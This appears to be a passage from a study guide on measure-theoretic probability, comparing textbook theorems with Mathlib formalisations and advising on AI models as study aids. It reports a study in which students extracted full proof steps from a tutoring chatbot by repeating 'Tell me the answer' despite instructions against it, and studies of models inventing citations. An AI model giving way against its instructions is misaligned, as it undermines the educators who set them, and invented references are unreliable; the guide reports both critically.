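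The same commenter also claimed, this time wrongly, that every open set in the product is a *basis set*, which restricts the action separately at each of finitely many histories. The policies that pull Lever 1 after at least one of the histories h and h′ form an open set that is not a basis set. Some of these policies pull Lever 2 after h but not h′, and others after h′ but not h. Separate restrictions that allowed both kinds would also allow policies that pull Lever 2 after both histories, which the set excludes. Drawing the four combinations of actions at h and h′ in a square makes this clear.

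### Checking hypotheses in Mathlib

A learner can test their knowledge of a textbook theorem by writing down its hypotheses from memory, comparing them with those of the formal version in Mathlib, and trying to explain each difference. Mathlib is the main mathematics library for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each formal theorem lists all its hypotheses. By July 2026 Mathlib contained 281,979 theorems, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026).

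Mathlib defines weak convergence using bounded continuous functions with nonnegative values, and includes a proof that this is equivalent to the textbook definition, which uses real values. Proving the equivalence is a good first exercise because the argument is simple. Adding a large enough constant to a bounded function makes it nonnegative and changes its expectation by the same constant.

Mathlib has the half of Prokhorov's theorem that says the closure of a tight set of probability measures is compact. It requires only a Hausdorff space, whereas Billingsley requires a metric space. But the agent papers need convergent subsequences, and a sequence in a compact set may have none if the set isn't metrizable. In *Prokhorov theorem #32701* (Gouëzel, 2025), the discussion that preceded Mathlib's version, Arav Bhattacharyya explains that his own version needed a countable base of open sets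 because its proof used sequences.

A formal theorem can also be weaker than its textbook counterpart. Mathlib has the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, which is the Riesz theorem for measures, but *Uniqueness in Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem* (Lin, July 2025) pointed out that the library didn't yet include a proof that the measure is unique. Without uniqueness, we can't identify ΔX with a set of linear maps.

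Mathlib includes theorems for building a joint measure from kernels and for decomposing a joint measure into a marginal and a kernel. Marion (2025), in *Formalization paper on probability theory*, reports that the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which does the first, entered Mathlib in March 2025. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib’s probability library*, describes the disintegration theorem, which does the second.

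Measurable selection is harder to check this way. Mathlib has basic facts about analytic sets, but the proof that they are measurable for the completion of every finite measure is in a separate project, in the file *FLT_Proofs.PureMath.AnalyticMeasurability*, which describes the proof as a candidate for Mathlib. To formalise a theorem about continuous selections in *Formalization of Michael Selection Theorem*, Formenti (2025) first had to formalise continuity for set-valued maps. The measurable selection theorems in Kechris are therefore probably not in Mathlib yet, and a learner should search the current documentation before relying on the library for them.

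*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) takes up that separate project and shows what careful attention to assumptions can achieve. A standard proof in statistical learning theory draws two samples and bounds the probability of a bad event, in which some hypothesis has a much higher error rate on the second sample than on the first. With uncountably many hypotheses, this event may not be Borel. Krapp and Wirth had earlier dealt with the problem by assuming that the largest gap between the two error rates is a Borel function of the samples.

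Gupta proves that the assumption is stronger than necessary. Let A be an analytic set of real numbers that isn't Borel. The hypotheses are the zero function and, for each a in A, the function that is 1 at a and 0 elsewhere. The true labels are all 0. With one training point x and one test point y, the bad event is that y is in A and differs from x. For a fixed x outside A, the set of bad y is A, so the event isn't Borel. But it is analytic, so it has a well-defined probability, which is all the proof needs. In Lean, the two conditions are `MeasurableSet` and `NullMeasurableSet`. Lemmas about the first didn't apply to the second, so Gupta had to rework part of the proof.

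Mathlib's generality can make a familiar theorem hard to recognise. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes a formalised undergraduate probability textbook whose Lean statements stay as close as possible to those in the text, so it is easier to learn to read Lean there than in Mathlib.

### AI models as study aids

As of late 2026, AI models can prove research-level theorems, so most of the exercises in these books are easy for them. A reader who uses a model may let it do the work they needed to do themselves. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 students in an undergraduate course on writing proofs. Some students, chosen at random, got earlier access to an AI chatbot and to a tool that commented on written proof attempts. They scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but their scores on the next exam, which they took without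 AI, were not significantly different from the other students' scores.

Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the next exam. Use of the feedback tool had no such association. Students chose how much to use each one, so part of the pattern may be struggling students asking for more help. The models were also from 2024, but a better model wouldn't remove the temptation to ask for the answer. Students got complete proof steps by repeating requests such as "Tell me the answer", even though the chatbot had instructions not to give those steps away. Someone studying alone has no exam to reveal the problem, so it is safer to write a full attempt before opening the chat.

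*Gen AI in Proof-based Math Courses* (Klawa, Rajpal and Thomas, 2025), a much smaller study, collected 19 survey responses from three courses that allowed AI, including one in topology. Most of the students who used AI found it more helpful for finding information than for proving statements. Correcting its proofs, which one student compared to "debugging code", is useful practice, although current models make fewer of the obvious errors that the student found.

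Models can also comment on a finished attempt, but their marks are only approximate. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) compared six model configurations with human graders on a discrete mathematics exam, and even the most accurate was off by an average of 8 points on the total score. Asking for the first step that doesn't follow is better than asking for a grade, because the reader can check the answer on paper. The reader can also ask the model to change one hypothesis, as in the interviews of Hariri and Chaudhary, and write down which step fails before seeing the model's answer.

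References need a different check. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, found errors in a high percentage of the citations that strong models such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 produced without a separate citation checker. The models invented theorem numbers and cited sources that didn't contain the claimed result. Newer models may not make checking easier. When *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer generations of three model families, the newer ones made 5.6 times as many reference-like mentions per attempt and 5.0 times as many fake ones, so the share of fakes fell by only about a tenth.

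Models can use web search to check their references. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), models with web search made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture. But much of these textbooks isn't on open web pages, and theorem numbers change between editions. If a model attributes a result to "Theorem 15.11 of Aliprantis and Border", the reader should open the third edition at p. 513 and compare the hypotheses.
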